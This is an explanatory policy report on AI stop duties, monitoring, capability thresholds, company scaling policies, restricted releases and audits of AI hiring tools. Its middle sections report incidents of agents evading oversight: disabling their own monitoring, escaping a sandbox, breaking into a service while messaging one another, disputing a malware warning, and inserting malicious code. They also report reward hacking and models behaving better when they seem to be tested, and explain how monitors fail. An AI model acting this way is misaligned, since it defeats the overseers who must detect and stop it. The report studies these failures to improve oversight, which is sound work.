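A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down. When it did so, it had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement reflected the safe-state problem, since an electricity company might depend on a model by the time its developer wanted to stop it. But the bill did not define "promptly" or specify how to weigh that risk.

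The most heated argument was about copies outside the developer's control. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot switch off the copies that other people download. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, said that the duty would kill open-source AI. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes the argument partly to the bill's drafting. In the list of what the duty covered, a June amendment limited modified and unmodified copies to those "controlled by a developer", but still included "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments added the limit there too.

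This answered the objection by excluding copies that nobody could recall. A developer could have met the shutdown duty while thousands of downloaded copies of a dangerous model kept running, or while a thief ran a stolen one. The bill dealt with those risks through separate duties to secure models and to take reasonable care before releasing them. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it also required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model. A cloud company could then have halted a customer's training run even if the customer refused to.

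### Stop duties in force in 2026

California and New York have since passed laws on the most advanced models, but neither law appears to revive the shutdown duty. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several such laws and codes, finds that they share requirements for transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

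Both laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives these as 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer could meet all of these deadlines while the model is still running.

Financial trading has a much closer equivalent, and an accident shows why it might need one. On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, placed millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that one of the regulator's charges was that Knight had no controls to halt a system when it behaved abnormally.

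EU rules for algorithmic trading, which the UK copied into its own law, require "kill functionality". The *General organisational requirements* say a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue, and must know which algorithm and which trader sent each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says "a single decision" should be enough to withdraw everything, though the firm does not need one physical button.

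The trading rules also deal with the safe state. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. The kill function cancels only orders that have not gone through, so if Knight had cancelled its orders after 45 minutes, it would still have owned everything it had bought. The rules therefore also require the system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

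These rules apply to trading algorithms whether or not they use AI. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing in February to make national supervision more consistent, and it briefly addresses the growing use of AI in trading.

### Exposure time

The time for which a system can do harm has three parts:

exposure time = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

A stop button shortens only the last part. The table applies the formula to the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people during a test, and to two linked incidents at OpenAI that summer.

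| Incident | Activity began | Alert | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | 25 July | Morning of 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI, break-in to an internal service | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July |
| OpenAI, agents on the internet | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July |

AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within the hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had gone undetected for two to three and a half days, depending on when it began on 25 July. Deciding to stop the agent and halting it therefore took up less than 2% of the exposure time. An alert an hour after the first unsanctioned action would have shortened the exposure by days, compared with at most an hour for an instant stop button.

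The alert also depended partly on luck. AISI had no purpose-built monitoring and relied on its general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network that the agent happened to be using. A diagram that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report covers 34.5 hours of the most serious sequence of events. During that time, a member of the public warned that the agent's code was malware, while the agent was still running and able to dispute the warning.

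In OpenAI's first incident, the alert came within a day, but OpenAI was slow to decide how to respond. OpenAI reports that responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and that the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required. The agents carried on until the service they had broken into failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day. Slow detection caused some of the delay, since responders found the full extent of the break-in only on 5 July. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages agents had been leaving for one another. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the second incident began a day later.

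Fully shutting down an AI system can take days. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. It then found another saved version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to quickly stop every copy they control, which they can't do without a complete list of those copies.

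OpenAI has since set times for the first two parts of the formula. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. If a critical security boundary appears to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this procedure doubt should lead to a pause, whereas the June test continued because nobody decided to stop it. The commitment is voluntary, and neither 30-minute period starts until the monitoring system detects something.

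### What logs and monitors add

A log records what a system did, which helps people work out what happened and repair the damage. AISI searched the transcripts of all 122 runs, by software and by hand, to find the 19 unsanctioned actions. But a log can prevent harm only if a person or a program reads it in time and can act on it. Before the markets opened on the day of Knight's losses, its systems generated internal messages that gave it a chance to find and fix the fault, but according to the SEC, the US markets regulator, Knight had not designed them as alerts.

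A monitor reads the record while the system is running, and either alerts someone or itself stops the system. OpenAI offers monitoring to companies that build on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor runs alongside the agent instead of holding each action for inspection. An action may therefore be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. A notice that the system has registered a block does not confirm that the agent has stopped.

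Coverage also depends on how a company connects to the model. The system can stop the agent on some connections but only send an alert on others, and it does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions, so those actions rely partly on approval prompts.

False alarms delay the decision to stop a dangerous session. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, staff receive about 109 alerts a day, about 100 of them false. At 30 minutes each, the alerts take about 55 hours to investigate, which is a full day's work for seven people. With only two people, the queue would grow every day. Pausing every flagged session automatically would remove the wait, but it would interrupt about 100 legitimate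 tasks a day, some perhaps halfway through a payment.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A monitor that examines one action at a time can also miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. The company added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

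A more capable agent may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A monitor therefore needs the same kind of separation from an agent as a live database does. The agent's account should not have permission to change the monitor or its alerts, and a separate system should send an alert if the monitor stops reporting.

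### What a stop duty should specify

A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14(4)(e) with a stop button even if nobody would notice a reason to press it until days after the harm began. To limit how long people are exposed to harm, a rule requiring a stop button must also specify who monitors the system, how quickly they must act, what authority they have and how often they practise. The table compares the AI Act, the trading rules and OpenAI's August commitment on each of these points.

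| | AI Act | EU trading rules | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | A competent person appointed by the deployer | The trader in charge and an independent risk function | Automated monitors, which page three teams |
| How quickly | No time set | In real time, with alerts within five seconds | Alert within 30 minutes, then 30 minutes to clear it or pause |
| Authority | The deployer must give the overseer the "necessary" authority | Risk staff must be able to challenge traders, and one decision must be enough to cancel all orders | The teams are expected to pause the activity |
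| Drills | None required | Yearly test of the arrangements for disruption and shutdown | None mentioned |

The right times depend on how fast the system can do harm. Five seconds makes sense for a firm that could lose $10 million a minute. The benefits office could allow longer if its payments leave in a single batch each night, because an official who stops the agent before then can prevent all the loss. If the agent pays claimants immediately, the office would also need automatic limits, such as a cap on how many payments the agent can change in an hour.

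The person monitoring the agent should be able to stop it without asking the team that depends on its output. She also needs to know that her employer will accept some false alarms, or she may wait for certainty while the harm continues.

A drill should time all three parts of the formula. The office could plant a suspicious payment to a fictitious claimant without warning the staff on duty, then record when the alert arrives, when someone decides to act and when the last copy of the agent stops. It should also check what happened to the payments in progress. If the official on the night shift has to phone a manager before pressing the button, the drill should take place at night and include the call.

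## Deployment tiers, capability thresholds and restricted access

A stop button matters only once an AI system is already running. Deployment tiers work earlier. They sort models by how dangerous they could be, and so determine which safeguards each model needs and who may use it. (The AI Act's high-risk class sorts systems by purpose instead.)

A tier has three parts: a measure that assigns models to it, the safeguards it triggers, and a boundary that confines the model and its users to the tier. Suppose a company restricts any model that can break into a bank's network to vetted security firms. The tier fails if the company's tests miss this ability in a model, if vetting a firm doesn't stop its staff from misusing the model, or if a stranger gets a firm's password.

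### Counting training operations

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

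Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are pieces of text, often parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

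A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test for dangerous abilities. But training compute predicts only loosely what a model can do. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, which it presented as performing about as well as its 405-billion-parameter model. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens took around 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

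Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a large one, is one way to get more ability from less training. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (two per parameter per token), and training the small model takes 6 × 10²³. Together these are less than half the threshold, and one of the Act's recitals says regulators should count the generation as well as the training. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it can gain much of its ability.

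Extra computation at run time further weakens the link between training computation and capability, because it can make a model more capable without adding to the training total. Suppose a model finds a working way into a network on 2% of its attempts, and software can detect when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, a user who pays for 100 of them has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Reasoning at length before answering is another use of run-time computation, and it has a similar effect on what models can do.

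California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, often far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and further training, much of which can be missed by a threshold applied to one model at a time.

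Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the US compute threshold to 10²⁵. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a tenfold lower threshold would delay the problem by about two years.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that takes better methods into account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued for comparing models by how well they predict text (Pachocki, 2026). He sees most other AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data.

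The calculation uses text that the model has not seen in training. At each token, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Then

loss = average of −ln(p) over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, equivalent to guessing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity and loss determine each other, so researchers often report the loss instead. They call it "pretraining loss" when they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well.

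Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. According to 机器之心, he prefers loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

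Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone moves past each threshold. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

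*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls the idea a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea but fair about its present state, because a limit without a number can't constrain any model. OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. When an agent escaped a sandbox in September, the company says, it halted both training and testing of its strongest models.

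Choosing the number would be hard because scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 50 tokens, the loss is 2 per token and the perplexity is 7.4. If another splits it into 40, the loss is 2.5 per token and the perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens removes this difference, but the choice of test text still matters. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own code and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but this doesn't mean Anthropic's model is better.

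Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) accepts this problem but says the trend within one company's models is informative enough to start with. It also quotes a researcher from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because efficiency accounts for much of recent progress.

### What a limit on perplexity would miss

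Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool, and gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table shows figures for four OpenAI models, taken from Kaplan's post as reproduced by 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones (see *Epoch AI*).

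| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's published graph is even more awkward for the proposal. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have let nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years go ahead. (The graph may not be exact. OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement.)

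Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. Developers can change how they finish pretraining, or add a second training goal, in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a bad score does the company almost no commercial harm. A bad capability score is harder to arrange, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it. This argument is strongest for models on sale. A company with a powerful model that only its own staff use could submit a poor capability score without losing customers, although its staff would know the score was too low.

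The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. The company says flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites misbehaviour scores from automated audits of four recent models (lower is better). The scores fall as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

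Four models from one company are limited evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being audited. OpenAI also has a serious argument. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan concedes this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. The two companies' positions depend mainly on whether those models will improve fast enough, and neither company has published evidence that settles this.

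Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the model's ability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track the share of model-building work that AI now does. A combination of measures would be harder to get around than any single number, but companies would have more to argue about when one measure crosses its threshold and the others don't.

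### What the companies' own tiers require

For several years, companies have tested for specific dangers under their own frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards. To test for such an ability, the developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

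The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
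| What a threshold triggers | For weapons, at least the protections already in place. For automated research, security projects, logging, alignment tests and public reports | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development too | Security against theft of the model, and a written case for its safety before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
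| How it can change | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company can revise it, and may loosen requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The company can revise it |

In all three, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic adds a check when its case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must then both approve the risk report.

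Anthropic's tier for weapons requires safeguards that include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and security for the model itself. The effectiveness of some of these safeguards can be measured. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many ways past the biological and chemical classifiers as all the participants in its reward programme together. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes between April and September. The company assessed its own result, but it used a comparison that it could have failed.

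The tier for automated research limits a model much less. Crossing that threshold commits Anthropic to projects, logs, tests and reports, but not to stopping anything. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a management rule that the company has written for itself. In the policy, Anthropic recommends that all developers who reach this point make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone.

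### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's tiers used to carry a stronger commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that wording in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if the company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

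In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they were rather negative about the change at first but then warmed to it. They expect it to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public attention that publishing a worrying report will not. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. They prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. Not everyone had read the promise as conditional. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to it.

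They also identify a weakness in any tier with burdensome consequences. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Milder consequences reduce that incentive, but they also make the tier less of a constraint. One way to address this is to have someone other than the developer measure the model's capabilities.

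Anthropic's remaining commitments to pause depend on its competitors. The company says that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched them. Neither condition is likely to hold often, because a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals will soon finish, and the second commitment does not apply if even one relevant competitor cannot make the argument. Anthropic can still pause for other reasons, and according to 机器之心 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that it would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

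Four of the five versions of the policy that Anthropic issued between February and July 2026 also changed how it defines a threshold. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, so models that normally improve by a factor of nine in a year would improve by a factor of 81.

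In the July version, Anthropic decided that AI doing a great deal of the research would not count as dramatic acceleration if overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had run out. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and level progress would not indicate that. AI could therefore become essential to building its own successors without reaching the threshold by the second route. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

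Some of the difficulty comes from the state of testing rather than any company's motives. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a 2025 call for proposals that commitments of this kind rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one, because a better prompt or more attempts might reveal it.

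### Restricted releases

A company that finds a model too dangerous for general sale can still offer it to selected users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model to chosen organisations so they could fix important programs before attackers had similar tools. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, OpenAI instead lets security professionals use more of its models' hacking abilities once they verify their identity.

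These programmes reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, and they give the company a name to investigate if something goes wrong. But an identity check can't establish how someone will use the model later, and it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving when the user is legitimate. For example, the UK AI Security Institute had permission to run Mythos 5 when the agent it was testing tried to get malicious code into a real project.

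Restricted access also becomes harder to enforce with each added user. Suppose 50 organisations each give 200 people access, and unauthorised people get into one account in 1,000 each year. The company should then expect about ten compromised accounts a year, however carefully it chose the organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems.

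If someone misuses an account, the company can close it and read the logs, because the model stays on the company's computers. If someone steals the weights, no access rule applies to the copy. Since May 2025, Anthropic's current security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, on the grounds that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such theft. Williams and Freund point out that protection against theft by the most capable states, which the old policy required at higher tiers, now appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

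### Models in use before release

Restricted release controls who outside the company can use a model, but the most capable models are often unreleased. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The latest scores 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Kaplan confirmed that the unreleased model with the lowest loss is the most powerful one in use inside the company, and a tier that takes effect on release would not yet have applied to it.

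Internal use carries its own risks. An AI system that helps build its successor could sabotage the work or speed up progress beyond what staff can supervise. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test, and a customer access list would not have prevented this. The US framework of August 2026 for testing models before release is voluntary. Even a mandatory test, if timed to public release, could come after months of use by the company's own staff and agents.

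Anthropic's policy covers part of this period by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. If staff start using such a model on 1 September and the company makes that determination on 10 September, the public analysis could arrive on 10 October, after nearly six weeks of use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also describes a review before internal deployment, along with sandboxes and blocking classifiers for models that staff use.

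Amodei has suggested a cooling-off period, which Kaplan supports. After finishing a new model, a company would wait a fixed number of days before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could test it first. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. A fixed wait is easy to verify and applies before the risky use begins, so it suits this purpose better than a rule tied to release. But it protects people only if the tests can find a problem within those days and the company will extend the wait if they find one.

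### Downloadable models and the value of a delay

Access tiers cannot restrict a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it without the developer's classifiers, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep using it even if the developer later decides to restrict access. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models also apply to downloadable ones, and may lead a developer to test more before publishing.

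Restricted access to one company's model protects people only until someone publishes a comparable model or another company sells one without restrictions. That delay can still help a lot if defenders use it to repair flaws. Suppose a downloadable model with the same hacking skills appears six months after a restricted release, and early users halve the number of unrepaired flaws every two months. By the time any attacker can download the model, only an eighth of the flaws remain. Even if attackers get into the restricted programme after two months, half the flaws have already been repaired, whereas a general release would have let them exploit all of the flaws from the first day.

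Whether a restricted release reduces the danger depends on how many flaws are fixed rather than how many are found. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that an early user has found but nobody has fixed, and many organisations take months to install an update. The choice of early users also matters. Large technology companies can hire people to work through thousands of reports, but much of the software they depend on comes from a few volunteers, who may not have early access or may have no time to deal with what the model finds. To do more than delay the danger, a developer could give those volunteers access and money, and count how many of the flaws have been fixed on users' machines before it opens the model to everyone.

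## Audits, certificates and compliance checklists

Developers that sort their own models into tiers also judge their own safeguards. In an audit, someone else checks those safeguards, and a certificate records that the check took place. The value of either depends on what the auditor examined.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can confirm that a document exists, that staff follow the procedure in it, or that outcomes improve. The table applies each check to the benefits office's rule that a human reviews every refusal.

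| The auditor checks that | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The manual contains the rule and names a manager responsible for it | Staff may ignore the manual |
| Staff follow the procedure | A sample of files carries signatures, dated before the letters went out | Officials may sign without reading |
| Outcomes improve | Experienced caseworkers decide a sample of cases afresh, and the auditor compares their answers with the software's and the officials' | The result may not hold for next year's software or caseload |

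Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the month's 1,000 files at random and finds a signature on every one. If officials had left 5% of the files unsigned, a sample of that size would include no unsigned files less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). She can therefore be about 95% confident that they signed at least 95% of the files. The work takes an hour and the conclusion is sound, but she would reach the same conclusion whether the officials had stopped all 100 of the software's wrong recommendations or none.

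To find out which, she could have caseworkers decide 200 of the files again without seeing the recommendation. If they find 20 wrong recommendations, and the officials had stopped two of those, the catch rate is 10%. At 45 minutes a file, this takes 150 hours, so an office that pays for its own audit has a reason to prefer the one-hour version. The estimate is rough, because two out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

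Accountants already sell something like the first two checks. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often of several months. A Type 2 report could confirm that officials signed every file for six months even if no one had checked whether the refusals were right.

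### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to make companies audit AI. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. Before using one, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

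The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate/selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

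This calculation describes what happened to applicants, unlike a search for signatures, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can comply by publishing that figure and can keep using the tool, although the employer may face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

The published figure may also describe other companies' applicants. The city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. In a hypothetical pool of ten employers, each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. The tool selects 20% of both sexes at nine of them, but 20% of men and 10% of women at the tenth. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5, but it can post the pooled ratio of 0.95 if it contributed its data.

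Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose this in the summary. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) studied audits made under the law and found problems with how reliable the data was and which groups it included. Their company sells software for these audits, so it has an interest in more demanding ones, but its staff also have practical experience making the calculations work.

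### Why a missing notice proved nothing

These requirements apply only if an employer's tool "substantially" assists or replaces a person's discretion, which the city defined narrowly. A tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person. A company that ranks applicants by an AI score, an interview and a test, all weighted equally, falls outside the law.

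The employer decides for itself whether the rule applies and doesn't have to file its analysis anywhere. Nobody outside can see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and many recruiters probably couldn't say themselves.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Eighteen employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3.3%) a notice.

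An employer with no audit report might use no AI in hiring, might use it but give it too little weight for the law to apply, or might be ignoring the law. These cases look the same from outside, so anywhere from none to all of the 373 employers without a report, some 95% of the total, could have been breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

Employers' discretion may also have skewed the published audits toward good results. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but an employer that received a bad result could also have reduced the weight it gave the tool, decided that the law no longer applied and posted nothing. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many employers, if any, had done so.

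The ambiguity also affected enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble identifying violations where employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants who didn't know that a tool had screened them had no reason to complain. In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, the State Comptroller, published an audit of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that across 32 companies, the department had found one instance of non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones.

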